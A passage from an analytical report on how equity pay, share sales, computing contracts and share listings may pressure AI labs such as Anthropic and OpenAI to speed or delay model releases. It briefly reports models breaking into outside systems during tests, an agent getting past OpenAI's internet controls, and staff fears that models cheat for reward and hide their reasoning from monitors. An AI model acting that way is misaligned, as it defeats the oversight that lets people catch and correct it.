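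Anthropic also slowed down. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a post of 31 August, it said it had stopped outside tests of its models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. It had also paused its riskier RL environments (the simulated settings in which models practise tasks) for several weeks. A month earlier, the company had disclosed that its models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. It later postponed pre-training, which may not affect customers for many months.

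Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed a model in its Muse series over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. He said this while suggesting that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, so the example helped his argument that companies can judge for themselves. No insider has confirmed his reason or said how long the delay lasted.

### Restraint before and after the incidents

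Almost all the restraint in 2026 followed an incident. In June, before the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic and OpenAI had both published essays on ways to slow AI development worldwide. Hindustan Times notes that Anthropic published its essay three days after filing confidentially for a share listing, and that OpenAI announced its own filing the same day it published its essay. Neither company paused its own training then. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed only in September, after a summer of disclosures, that development should slow down.

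OpenAI's responses to internal warnings support the same conclusion. Employees raised concerns months before the attack, and executives reportedly told them that the tests had to keep to the release schedule. In September researchers raised concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra, and the company cancelled the launch. The comparison is imperfect because the models were different and the later concerns may have been more serious. Still, the most obvious change between the two cases was that everyone had seen the danger and the company had been publicly embarrassed by it.

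It matters which of those two things made the difference. A lab that learns from an accident that its models are more dangerous than it believed should slow down even if nobody outside knows, whereas one that fears lawsuits and bad publicity might slow down only while people are watching. The events of September give some support to the first explanation. According to the Press Trust of India, an agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) got past OpenAI's internet controls on 20 September, and the company had already stopped the affected training run when it reported this several days later. It had not waited for an outsider to expose the problem, although by then it knew that journalists and regulators were paying attention.

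Companies may also slow down for reasons other than safety. Some sceptics cited by Hindustan Times think the companies' high computing costs gave them financial reasons to delay selling shares to the public. If a delay can save money or give a company time to improve a product, it is as unreliable a guide to the company's caution as an early launch is.

The earlier delays of Claude and of OpenAI's open-weight model suggest that labs can hold back a release without an accident to prompt them. But the labs had less to lose in those cases, because Anthropic had no established business to protect in 2022 and OpenAI's open-weight model was not its main product. There is no public case from 2026 in which a lab shelved a finished flagship model on its own initiative before any serious incident. Labs have no duty to announce that they have postponed a launch, however, so such cases may have happened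 without becoming public.

### Staff who want to slow down

By November 2026, employees at Anthropic and OpenAI were arguing about whether some models should be released. Mills (2026) reported the dispute for Axios in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drawing on more than two dozen sources. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, employees worry that RL can teach a capable model to cheat to earn its reward, and that the most advanced models increasingly hide their reasoning from the people who monitor them. Some employees think the companies can fix these problems, while others want them to stop training new models.

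Some employees also fear that executives will put profit before safety. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* notes that the employees making this accusation are unnamed and that Axios includes no response to it from executives. Two dozen sources are enough to show that the disagreement is real, but not how common each view is among the two companies' thousands of employees. Worried employees are also more likely to speak to a reporter.

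In reply to the wider concerns, OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back a release even when doing so was costly, and that keeping a model internal did not make it safe. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that Anthropic had delayed the pre-training of a recent model to strengthen its security. CoinGape's *Anthropic and OpenAI Employees Raise Safety Concerns Over Unreleased AI Models* reports that OpenAI confirmed, in a document of 18 November, that it had postponed releases and suspended training for the same purpose.

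As Anthropic points out, an unreleased model can speed up a lab's own research, which complicates the case for delay. A lab could stop launching products and still race, while learning less from customers and facing less outside scrutiny. Employees who ask for a later release are therefore asking for something quite different from those who ask for a halt to training, because only a halt directly limits what the lab builds next.

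The dispute also shows that not all staff favor the choice that would make them the most money. Employees who own shares in a company stand to lose money if it shelves a profitable model. In September Drake Thomas, who works on safety at Anthropic, wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground" for a slightly better chance of surviving AI, Hindustan Times reports. Another Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned the same week over the danger. They may be unusual, and neither was in charge of a launch date.

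## What frontier labs pay for

Labs pay their staff largely in shares, so employees who call for a slower pace often have a lot of money at stake. The fullest public account of these arrangements is the prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October 2026, before listing on Nasdaq. OpenAI has filed its papers confidentially, and its chief executive has said it won't list before 2027, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO*. Most information about OpenAI's pay therefore comes from press reports.

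### Pay at the top of Anthropic

Dario Amodei received $17.96 million for 2025, of which only $654,167 was salary, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. About $9.3 million came as restricted stock units (RSUs), which are shares the company hands over once certain conditions are met. Another $4 million came as options, which let him buy shares at a fixed price. Most of the rest paid for his security or came from selling shares back to the company. His sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president, received the same salary and equity. The listed items add up to the full amount for each of them, so neither total includes a cash bonus.

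The Amodeis' RSUs vest in stages while they stay at the company, but only if the registration statement for the share listing takes effect. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic CEO's $18 Million Pay Was Mostly Stock And Options* calls this requirement the "performance condition" of the awards made in 2026. Each of the Amodeis received about 4.6 million RSUs with this condition between June 2025 and July 2026. Once fully vested, each person's RSUs would be worth $384 million at the listing price of $83.

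This condition gives the executives a strong reason to complete a listing, but it rewards a model launch only indirectly. A successful launch might have helped to attract investors, while a serious accident in the weeks before the listing could have ruined it. Private companies also often use this kind of condition for tax reasons, since staff could otherwise owe income tax on shares they can't sell. The listing went ahead in November 2026, so the only remaining condition is that the executives stay at the company.

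Anthropic says its executive pay is meant to retain leaders and align their interests with long-term shareholder value. Neither account of the prospectus mentions a bonus for launching a model or pay tied to safety.

Anthropic has a clawback policy that lets it recover pay after it corrects accounts it has already published (a financial restatement). If executives cut a test short and the model then helped someone carry out a cyberattack, the accounts could still be accurate, and the policy would then give Anthropic no claim on the executives' pay.

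Other terms could make executives more cautious. They are barred from hedging their shares, so they bear the loss if the price falls while they hold the stock. Under agreements signed in October 2026, each of the Amodeis would receive two years' salary and an extra year of vesting if the company dismissed them without cause. An executive fired for resisting a launch would therefore lose less. This protection probably matters little for the founders, who jointly hold 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, according to the newsletter thezvi.

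The people who oversee the executives have different financial interests. Outside directors will receive $100,000 a year in cash and $325,000 in stock, so they gain when the share price rises. By contrast, Neil Shah, who chairs the Long-Term Benefit Trust, receives a fixed annual fee for that work, Financial Express reports.

### Dates when shares turn into money

Before Anthropic was listed, its staff could sell their shares only occasionally. The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* describes a 2025 buyback for current and former employees with at least two years' service. Each could sell up to 20% of their shares, to a maximum of $2 million.

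A share sale gives staff a reason to hurry a launch only if the launch can still affect the sale price. Anthropic released Claude 4 on 22 May 2025 and, according to the prospectus, bought back shares from staff in June. But it paid the price that investors had agreed in March, so the launch couldn't raise what staff received.

OpenAI's sale later that year fits the theory better. Reuters reported on 6 August 2025 that OpenAI was discussing a sale of employees' shares at a valuation of $500 billion. The company launched GPT-5 the next day, and staff sold $6.6 billion of shares at that valuation in October. Investors could take the new model into account before they paid. But the timing doesn't show that OpenAI chose either date because of the other, and a company that releases models every few months will often have a release close to a share sale.

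Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic have together sold $14 billion of stock this way, according to *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026). These sales let employees profit from a launch long before anyone knows whether the model will cause serious harm.

Anthropic's listing set new dates for employees to sell their shares. They could sell 10% on the first day of trading and may sell another 35% after the first quarterly results, expected early in 2027, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. After that, most must use a written trading plan that commits them to the number of shares, the price and the date of each sale. Many must wait 60 days after making the plan before they can sell.

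For an employee with 10,000 shares, a launch that raised the price by $10 would add $35,000 to her sale after the first results, but only if it came before that sale. If it came later, she would still gain on the 5,500 shares she had left, provided the price held. Once she is selling a few hundred shares at a time under a trading plan, moving a launch by two weeks would make far less difference to her.

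Trading plans exist mainly to prevent insider dealing, by stopping employees from suddenly choosing a sale date to suit a launch they know about. An employee with authority over a launch can still choose its date to suit a sale she has already scheduled.

The founders, who have the most influence over releases, must wait longest to sell. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*, they can transfer up to 29% of the shares covered by their agreements after the results for the first quarter of 2027 or after 180 days, whichever comes first. Most of the rest stays locked up until the third-quarter results or for a year. Launching a few weeks early in the winter of 2026–27 would do little to raise the price they eventually get, while an accident before they can sell could lower it a great deal. The lock-up works like a short deferral of pay, except that it ends whether or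 not anything has gone wrong.

New grants can give staff a reason to prefer a later launch. Suppose a company's shares are worth $20 and a launch will raise them to $26. An employee who receives options the day before the launch can buy at $20, so she is $6 ahead on each share once the price rises. If she receives them the day after, she has to pay $26 and has gained nothing yet. RSUs have the same effect if the company promises her a fixed dollar value, because she receives more units when the price is low. An employee about to receive a grant would therefore want the launch to come after it, while a colleague about to sell shares would want the launch sooner.

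### The contest for staff

Stock-based pay at OpenAI averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across roughly 4,000 employees. Jacobs, in *OpenAI's employee compensation dwarfs every major tech IPO*, cites this figure from *The Wall Street Journal*, which found it was 34 times the average at 18 other large technology companies in the year before they went public. The Journal also estimated that stock pay would reach 46% of OpenAI's revenue for the year, compared with a typical 6% at companies about to go public.

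OpenAI had also reserved stock worth about 10% of the company for employees, on top of $80 billion in shares already issued to them. Together these came to about 26% of the company, then valued at $500 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly sets aside $50 billion for employee stock program*. If a launch raised the company's value by 1%, those shares would gain $1.3 billion. This shows how much staff as a group could gain from a successful launch, but not how much more they would gain by launching a month earlier.

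Rivals' offers helped push pay this high. Jacobs reports that in 2025 Meta tried to recruit senior researchers and executives with offers of several hundred million dollars each, and occasionally up to $1 billion. More than 20 people left OpenAI for Meta. OpenAI responded in August by giving some of its research and engineering staff one-off awards, a few worth millions.

*The Verge* reported that Sam Altman announced the awards on the eve of GPT-5's launch and that OpenAI would pay them in quarterly instalments over two years. Despite the timing, the awards seem intended to retain staff rather than reward the launch. Altman linked them to the market for technical staff, and a payment spread over two years rewards people for staying.

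Large offers from rivals could speed up or delay releases. A researcher who is about to leave may want her model out first, so that she gets the credit and can sell her shares at a higher price. Managers may also want a successful launch to persuade the remaining staff that their shares will keep rising. But losing a researcher halfway through a project may delay it. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* notes that Anthropic's prospectus lists failure to retain key staff as a risk.

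Competition for staff has also shortened the wait for shares. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Outpaces Tech Companies With $1.5 Million Stock Compensation Per Employee* reports that OpenAI told staff it would end the six-month wait before new employees' equity starts to vest. The company wanted new staff to take risks without fearing dismissal before they received their first shares, according to *The Wall Street Journal*, which reported the decision in December 2025. Many technology companies make new staff wait a year.

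A shorter wait for equity could help new safety testers speak up. Under the old rule, a tester who objected to a launch in her fifth month and lost her job would also have lost all her equity, whereas now she would keep part of it. But a developer who rushes a product and leaves after four months also keeps part, so the change reduces the financial risk of being careless too. Nobody has published data that would show which effect is larger.

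OpenAI offers equity even for jobs that call for caution. Around the end of 2025, it advertised for a head of preparedness at $555,000 a year plus equity. Under Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a fixed salary would be better for that job. But a competitive salary without equity might have to be several times larger, given what OpenAI's engineers earn.

### Awards that name a product

Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, and Meta are listed companies, so their staff can sell vested shares on the stock exchange without waiting for a tender offer. Both companies earn most of their money from advertising, so releasing an AI model a month early should affect their share prices less than it would affect the value of OpenAI or Anthropic.

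Share prices still matter a great deal to their executives. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, received $10.9 million in 2025, most of it for security, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei made US$18 million in 2025*. By a second measure, which includes changes in the value of unvested shares, he earned $213.9 million.

Elon Musk's pay comes closest to being tied to a product. SpaceX, which owns xAI according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*, has promised him extra shares if its market value reaches $7.5 trillion and it puts a million people on Mars. A successful AI model could help raise the market value, but there is no mention of one in the award, and releasing a chatbot a month earlier would hardly help SpaceX meet the Mars condition sooner.

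Tesla's 2025 award to Musk sets more specific targets. Shareholders agreed to give him shares if he meets targets for market value together with targets for profits or products. The product targets include delivering a million humanoid robots, putting a million robotaxis into commercial operation and signing up 10 million subscribers to its driving software. Tesla isn't a frontier lab, but all three products depend on AI.

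These targets reward deployment and include no measure of safety. A million robotaxis count towards the award whether they crash often or rarely, although frequent crashes would presumably make the target harder to reach. Musk has to wait at least seven and a half years for the shares to vest, so he gains little directly by reaching a target a month early, unless the ten-year deadline is close. A lab that promised its chief executive shares for reaching a million users of a new model by December would create a much stronger reason to hurry.

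### OpenAI's exit agreements

Employers can also use equity to keep people quiet. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused, or who later broke the promise, could lose their vested equity. The agreement also barred signers from revealing that it existed.

Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He said the clause should never have been in the documents and he hadn't known about it. *Vox* then published company papers with his signature that gave OpenAI broad powers to cancel equity. The signature makes his claim not to have known about the clause less convincing, though a chief executive may sign papers without reading every clause.

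OpenAI could also exclude former employees from tender offers. That can be almost as serious as losing the shares, because shareholders in a private company may have no other way to sell. Within days of the first report, OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their vested equity. It also released them from their promise not to criticise the company, except where the company had made the same promise to them. In June, CNBC reported that OpenAI would let former employees take part in tender offers on the same terms as current staff.

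The threat could have kept former employees quiet even though OpenAI never carried it out. Someone with $2 million in equity would need a strong reason to risk losing it. Nobody can count the warnings that people withheld, so the effect of the agreements is unknown.

Malus and clawback rely on the same power to take equity away. Forfeiture punishes recklessness when an investigation finds that a manager hid failed tests, but it punishes the person who reports those tests if the trigger is criticism of the company or a vague term such as "disloyalty". Silence can also make early launches easier, because a lab faces less pressure to delay a model if nobody outside hears about the problems. However, the OpenAI agreements had less direct influence on arguments inside the company because they applied to people who were leaving.

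Withdrawing the agreements did not remove every financial risk of speaking out. Employees who lose their jobs usually forfeit unvested equity, and OpenAI's 2024 promises covered only vested equity. Nolan (2026) argues in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that OpenAI's dismissal of safety staff shows how far labs alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. Staff who see a colleague dismissed, for whatever reason, may keep quiet to protect their own equity.

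### Staff who put money second

Some employees have given up large sums, or been willing to. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign the exit agreement, although he believed this would cost him equity that made up about 85% of his family's net worth. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 before his equity had vested, NDTV reported. Both actions are stronger evidence than a statement such as Drake Thomas's, because people can say they would sacrifice money without giving any up.

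But people who resign also give up their influence over release dates. If those who care least about money are the most likely to leave, the remaining staff will on average care more about it. A few well-known resignations can therefore show that some people at a lab don't put money first, but they don't show this about the people who set launch dates.

Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give 80% of their equity in the company to charity. If a founder owns shares worth $10 billion and a launch raises their value by $100 million, the founder would keep only $20 million of the gain. That is unlikely to matter much to someone who is already a billionaire.

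The pledge makes greed a less likely explanation for the founders' decisions, but they still have a reason to want a high share price. A founder who hopes to pay for medical research has $80 million more to give if the launch succeeds. Someone who sincerely believes that the money will save lives may feel more justified in hurrying than someone who would spend it on themselves.

Pledging stock to charity also brings voting power at Anthropic. Thezvi explains that employees hold a special class of shares with votes on certain matters, and that the votes are allocated almost entirely in proportion to the stock each employee has pledged. Together with the founders, these employees can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The votes therefore go to people who have shown they will give up money, which doesn't establish how careful they would be about releasing a model.

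Anthropic's decisions in November 2026 don't fit a simple money motive either. It announced a delay to work on its most advanced models in the same month that its employees could first sell shares on the stock exchange. If it had cared only about the share price, it would have had good reason to hold off on the announcement. But postponing pre-training probably cost it little revenue in the short term, and some investors may have seen caution as a reason to trust the company.

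### What would connect pay to a release date

None of these accounts of contracts, filings and share sales ties a pay term to a particular model's release date or describes anyone moving a launch to suit a vesting date or tender offer. They show that many employees could make large sums from a successful launch and, at Anthropic, when they could collect. The insiders who told reporters about the hurried launches of GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 attributed the rush to competition with Google, not to pay. That is weak evidence against a pay motive, because few people would admit to one and their colleagues might not know about it.

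The best evidence would be a lab's internal schedules, showing each model's planned launch date and every later change to it, compared with the dates when the people who approved those changes could sell shares. If the lab moved launches earlier mainly when its decision-makers were about to sell, and not when only junior staff were, the pattern would be hard to explain by competition, which affects the lab in the same way whoever is about to sell. Records of how long testers had before each launch would show whether the lab had shortened testing to launch sooner.

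Now that Anthropic has published its rules for selling shares, outsiders could attempt a rougher test by counting the launches in the four weeks before each set of quarterly results. Many employees can sell shares or make new trading plans after those results. These four-week periods make up 31% of the year, so about two of every six launches would fall in them by chance. Four or more of six would do so about 8% of the time, so one year of launches would be weak evidence. Companies may also launch before their results to please investors, which would produce the same pattern even if no employee sold a share.

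## Funding rounds, computing contracts and share listings

A lab has to pay for a model long before the model earns anything. It raises money from investors and signs contracts for computing capacity, often a year or more before it needs the machines. It trains a model on those machines, releases it and shows investors the new revenue. Then it raises more money, usually at a higher share price, and signs computing contracts for the next model.

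Anthropic has repeated this cycle on a growing scale. By June 2026 it had raised $141.1 billion, thezvi reports. It buys computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Its revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters of 2026, from $4.7 billion to $11.6 billion, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026), and reached $16.96 billion in the third. In November the company raised about $105 billion more by listing on Nasdaq and selling shares privately to other technology companies.

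A lab that orders capacity this early has to guess how popular its future models will be. If it orders too little, it has to turn customers away or pay extra for capacity at short notice. Anthropic blamed a fall in its third-quarter profit margin mainly on $5 billion of expensive short-term capacity, according to Sacra, which researches companies for investors. If a lab orders too much, it pays for machines before it has the revenue to cover them. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that this could reduce its margins.

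Release dates make the guess harder. Suppose a lab has agreed to pay $500 million a month for new capacity from January, when it expects to launch a model that will bring in an extra $600 million a month. If testers hold the model back until April, the lab pays $1.5 billion before the model earns anything. A lab with $10 billion in cash can cover that, but one with $1 billion has to launch or find new investors before the March payment.

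The lab owes the $1.5 billion no matter when it launches, so the contract doesn't add to the cost of waiting. That cost is $1.8 billion in lost revenue, with or without the contract. But the contract can leave a lab too short of cash to wait. A lab may also have a use for the new machines during a delay. Anthropic says its customers want more capacity than it has, so it could use new machines to run its existing models.

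### How much Anthropic has promised to pay

Published totals for Anthropic's computing contracts range from about $450 billion to $895 billion. The lowest comes from *The Wall Street Journal* and the highest from the amended prospectus of 2 November, which The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) summarises. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) explains that the company blacked out the total in its October prospectus, so journalists made their own estimates, counting different things. The article compares figures from Reuters and MarketWatch. Muppidi and Hirsch's *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business* reports that *The New York Times* arrived at the same total as MarketWatch.

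| Total | Where it comes from | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| About $450 billion | *The Wall Street Journal* | Cloud contracts over seven to ten years, most of which Anthropic can't cancel |
| At least $518 billion | Reuters, from an earlier confidential draft | Expected spending over ten years, about 80% of it payable whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity |
| Up to $807 billion | MarketWatch and *The New York Times* | The most that the listed contracts could cost, including spending that Anthropic may be able to avoid |
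| $895.4 billion | Anthropic's amended prospectus | Purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure |

The last figure is the best guide to what Anthropic has agreed to buy, because it comes from the company itself. But the amount Anthropic must pay even if its sales are lower than expected is more relevant to pressure on release dates. According to Reuters, that amount was about $414 billion in September. It includes large contracts with Google and Amazon, whereas Anthropic can end its SpaceX lease from 2027 with 90 days' notice.

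Most of these payments are years away, and some are due as late as 2045. Anthropic has to pay $69.8 billion within 12 months. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. The November share sales raised this to roughly $237 billion, ignoring fees and anything it has earned or spent since. It could therefore pay the next year's commitments three times over without any revenue.

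Anthropic's computing contracts will be harder to pay for in later years. Tom's Hardware estimates that five of the largest will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers have delivered the hardware. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year, so it would have to grow by half to match the cost of those five contracts. Understanding AI estimates that the company needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The contracts give Anthropic a strong reason to keep releasing better models, but much less reason to release a particular model a month earlier.

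### Anthropic's warnings to investors

Anthropic plans to use its AI models to build better ones, a process called recursive self-improvement. By thezvi's reading, the company claims in its prospectus that it will lose to rivals if it doesn't achieve this. It also acknowledges that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. If the plan works, testing could therefore fall behind even without anyone at the company choosing to shorten it.

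Jay Ritter, an expert on share listings, told CBS News that companies planning to go public usually disclose many risks. The warning is therefore not evidence that Anthropic has already released a model it had no time to test.

Anthropic has good reason to worry about rivals. Many customers have no long-term contract, and five of them supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, Muppidi and Hirsch report. Thezvi attributes slower growth in the third quarter partly to the poor reception of several Claude models and to the strength of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. But OpenAI only began releasing Astra in September, the last month of the quarter, so it can't explain much of the slowdown. Revenue still rose 47% over the previous quarter, so at worst a few weak months seem to have slowed Anthropic's growth without reducing its existing sales.

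Listed companies also publish their results every quarter. In *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*, the consultancy Forrester expects investors to demand predictable growth and profit. It thinks this will affect how Anthropic prices and prioritises its products, but doesn't expect a sudden change in the company's product plans.

### The price of a week's delay

In June 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of a new model because of security concerns (Fortune, 2026). Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had worked on the government's AI Action Plan, objected in his essay *35 thoughts on what has happened and what America should do*. He argued that labs recover much of a model's training cost in the few months after its release, before rivals catch up and profit margins shrink, so "every week of delay is eating into the narrow window" (quoted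 in Willison, 2026).

Dean Ball had an interest in the matter because he had recently announced that he was joining OpenAI to build a policy team, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. He was also writing about a delay the government had requested, not one a lab had chosen so that it could do more testing. The lost revenue would be the same in both cases, but a lab that chooses to wait may gain something, such as a lower risk of an expensive accident.

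In an invented example, a lab's current model earns $60 million a week in profit. Its next model would earn $200 million a week until a rival matches it, and $80 million a week after that. The rival will launch 12 weeks after the lab's planned date, whatever the lab does. Each week of delay before then costs the lab $140 million, the difference between the two models' weekly profits. A four-week delay therefore costs $560 million, a third of the extra profit the new model would have earned before the rival launched.

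Now suppose the rival can start catching up only after the lab launches, and always needs 12 weeks to do so. If the lab waits a week, the rival also catches up a week later. The lab still gets 12 weeks at $200 million. It has one more week at $60 million and one fewer at $80 million, so the delay costs only $20 million.

Ball's argument fits the $140 million case better. It is a reasonable description of two leading labs developing models at the same time, since neither has to wait for the other's launch. But some rivals learn from released models. Morningstar's *Moats and Monetization in AI* (2026) attributes the performance of Chinese open-weight models partly to distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer that relies on distillation can't start until it has access to the original model. The cost of a delay is probably between the two results.

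It also depends on how far profits fall once rivals catch up. Anthropic's could fall a long way. Tom's Hardware estimates that in the first half of 2026 the company kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying to run its models for customers, or 66 cents after marketing and partners' fees. In July, Meta, SpaceX and the Chinese lab Moonshot all released competitive models within eight days. SpaceX charged less than half the price of Claude Opus 4.8, according to Big Technology's *AI Model Prices Are Falling At The Worst Moment*.

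In *Up the Stack*, Narayanan and Kapur expect competition to push the price of using a model down towards the cost of running it. Morningstar is more optimistic about the leading labs, partly because customers' use of the labs' products helps the labs improve the next ones.

Either view gives labs a reason to hurry. If rivals can quickly undercut a new model, it earns most of its profit in the first weeks. But Narayanan and Kapur expect labs to respond by making it harder for customers to switch. Labs would then have more to gain from signing customers early, and one that launched a month after its rival could lose years of revenue from some of them.

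### Investments with conditions

Investors sometimes promise money that a lab receives only after a particular event. In 2025 the Japanese investment group SoftBank agreed to put up to $40 billion into OpenAI, but could reduce this to up to $20 billion if OpenAI hadn't restructured its business by the end of the year. OpenAI completed the restructuring in October. Releasing a model would not have met SoftBank's condition.

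Anthropic's funding from Amazon could reward a model release more directly. Amazon's commitment of up to $33 billion includes instalments that depend on milestones, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. If one of these milestones is a sales target, a release could help Anthropic reach it sooner.

However, the remaining money is unlikely to affect the date of any single launch. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, citing Amazon's quarterly report, puts the unused part at $15 billion. The arrangement expires 30 months after an event that lets investors cash out, such as a listing. Anthropic could release many models in that time, and it already has far more than $15 billion in cash. A condition like this would put much more pressure on a lab running out of money with one model almost ready.

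### OpenAI waits and Anthropic lists

Anthropic announced on 1 June 2026 that it had confidentially submitted draft paperwork to list its shares. *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*, in the Washington Examiner, reported analysts' argument that going first could be decisive because investors might not have the appetite for two such listings at once. A lab that wants to list sooner also needs impressive revenue sooner, which can push it to release models faster.

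After the alarm over AI safety in September, OpenAI postponed its share listing, citing safety. It now expects to list in 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Closes Up 17% While Nasdaq Falls*.

OpenAI also had a financial reason to wait. Augment cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had revenue of about $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of about 122% of that, or roughly $7 billion. Anthropic's operating loss for the first half of the year was $693 million, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Investors would have compared the two companies, and OpenAI may have preferred to show them better results in 2027. OpenAI's figures are unaudited, and it may calculate its costs differently from Anthropic.

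If the analysts were right that going public first is an advantage, OpenAI gave up something valuable by postponing its listing, which supports its claim that safety mattered. But it gave up less if it expected its shares to sell badly, and postponing a listing doesn't delay any model. OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of caution because it kept a finished product off the market.

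Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called for caution in an essay on 12 September, writing that slowing AI development by a year or two could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used the time well (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). Anthropic listed ten weeks later, and Amodei said that day that the company would take as long as necessary to be confident its models were safe. He added that "we will not bend to either business or political pressure" and that the money from the listing strengthened the company's resolve (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*).

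The prospectus is less bold than Amodei's public statement. Thezvi reads it as playing down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety, and as making clear that Anthropic won't slow frontier AI development on its own. Amodei was addressing the public on a day of celebration, while Anthropic's lawyers had to avoid promising investors anything the company might not do. Anthropic had been planning the listing since at least June, so the listing can't have been a response to the events of September.

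Some commentators question the labs' motives for calling for a slower pace. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggests that spending billions on a race to build the most capable models may not be the best sales pitch. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, accepts that the labs may be sincere, but thinks they would also benefit strategically from time to deal with imbalances created by rapid progress. A lab can have both motives, and they will lead to the same decision until caution starts to cost the lab money.

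It is unclear whether OpenAI or Anthropic now has more reason to hurry. OpenAI doesn't have to impress public investors this winter, but if it is still losing billions of dollars a quarter, it will have to raise more money from private ones. Anthropic has enough money that it doesn't need to raise more soon, but it will have to publish its results every quarter.

Anthropic sold its shares at $83. They opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed that day at $97.17, 17% above the offer price and 13% below the opening price. Before trading began, the research firm PitchBook had valued them at $79, according to The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026). PitchBook expects 2027 to be the weakest year in its forecast, as existing holders become free to sell in stages around the first results. The first day's price can't show whether investors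 approve of Amodei's caution, because they were also judging the company's growth and the wider market for AI shares.

### Whether cash lets a lab wait

A lab with enough money can afford to delay a launch. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about $1.3 billion a week. If a new model would raise that by 10%, an eight-week delay would cost about $1 billion in revenue, or less than 1% of the cash and short-term investments Anthropic held before it listed.

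Anthropic could probably survive a much longer pause. If its annual revenue levelled off at $68 billion, the five large contracts made up its whole annual computing bill of $103 billion, and its other operating costs stayed at about $31 billion a year, it would lose $66 billion a year. At that rate, $237 billion would last about three and a half years. The money would run out sooner if Anthropic had to pay for other contracts, and later if it cancelled some contracts or rented out spare capacity.

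The share price would fall long before the money ran out, though, because investors have paid for growth. Some staff would leave for rivals as their shares lost value. For a lab as rich as Anthropic, the pressure to release comes more from the risk of losing share value and staff than from the risk of missing a payment. OpenAI may be in a different position if its reported losses have continued.

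Money can also pay for faster development. Tom's Hardware estimates that training, research and internal use took up at least two-thirds of Anthropic's spending on computing in the first half of 2026. Anthropic doesn't publish how much of that went to safety. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, extra resources can make labs safer when there are few labs, but more dangerous when there are many.

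### Who could stop or force a release

Voting control can protect a lab that wants to delay a release. Anthropic's founders jointly hold a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a single Class T share, which elects four of the seven directors. The founders' 50.1% doesn't apply to the election of those four, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic closes its first session at $97.17*.

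Public investors hold Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Amazon and Google hold Class N shares, which generally carry no votes, although each company's stake was worth more than $100 billion at the listing price. Both companies also compete with Anthropic, sell it computing capacity and resell Claude to their own customers, so they could still put pressure on it through their contracts.

Suppose Anthropic delays a model by three months and its share price falls by a fifth. Shareholders at most companies could try to replace the board, but Anthropic's public shareholders could not outvote the founders or choose the trust's four directors. The directors would also have a legal basis for defending the delay, because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' profits.

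The same structure does less to stop a launch that the founders want. If the trustees think a model needs another month of testing, they can't use their Class T share to vote against its release. They could choose different directors, but the launch may be only days away. The trust must approve some decisions, including any decision to proceed partly because rivals' models are already dangerous. However, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and thezvi regards it as a good governance body rather than an AI safety body.

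Anthropic's founders can therefore delay a release even if shareholders want them to hurry. But the founders may themselves believe that Anthropic has to stay at the frontier to have any influence over how others develop AI. In that case, they could use the same power to release a model over the objections of more cautious investors.

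## Statistical studies of deadlines and vesting dates in other industries

There are too few frontier labs, and too few public records of their schedules, to measure how much a payday or a deadline changes their launch dates. Other industries have thousands of companies and decades of records, so researchers can compare what managers do when a payday is near with what the same managers do at other times.

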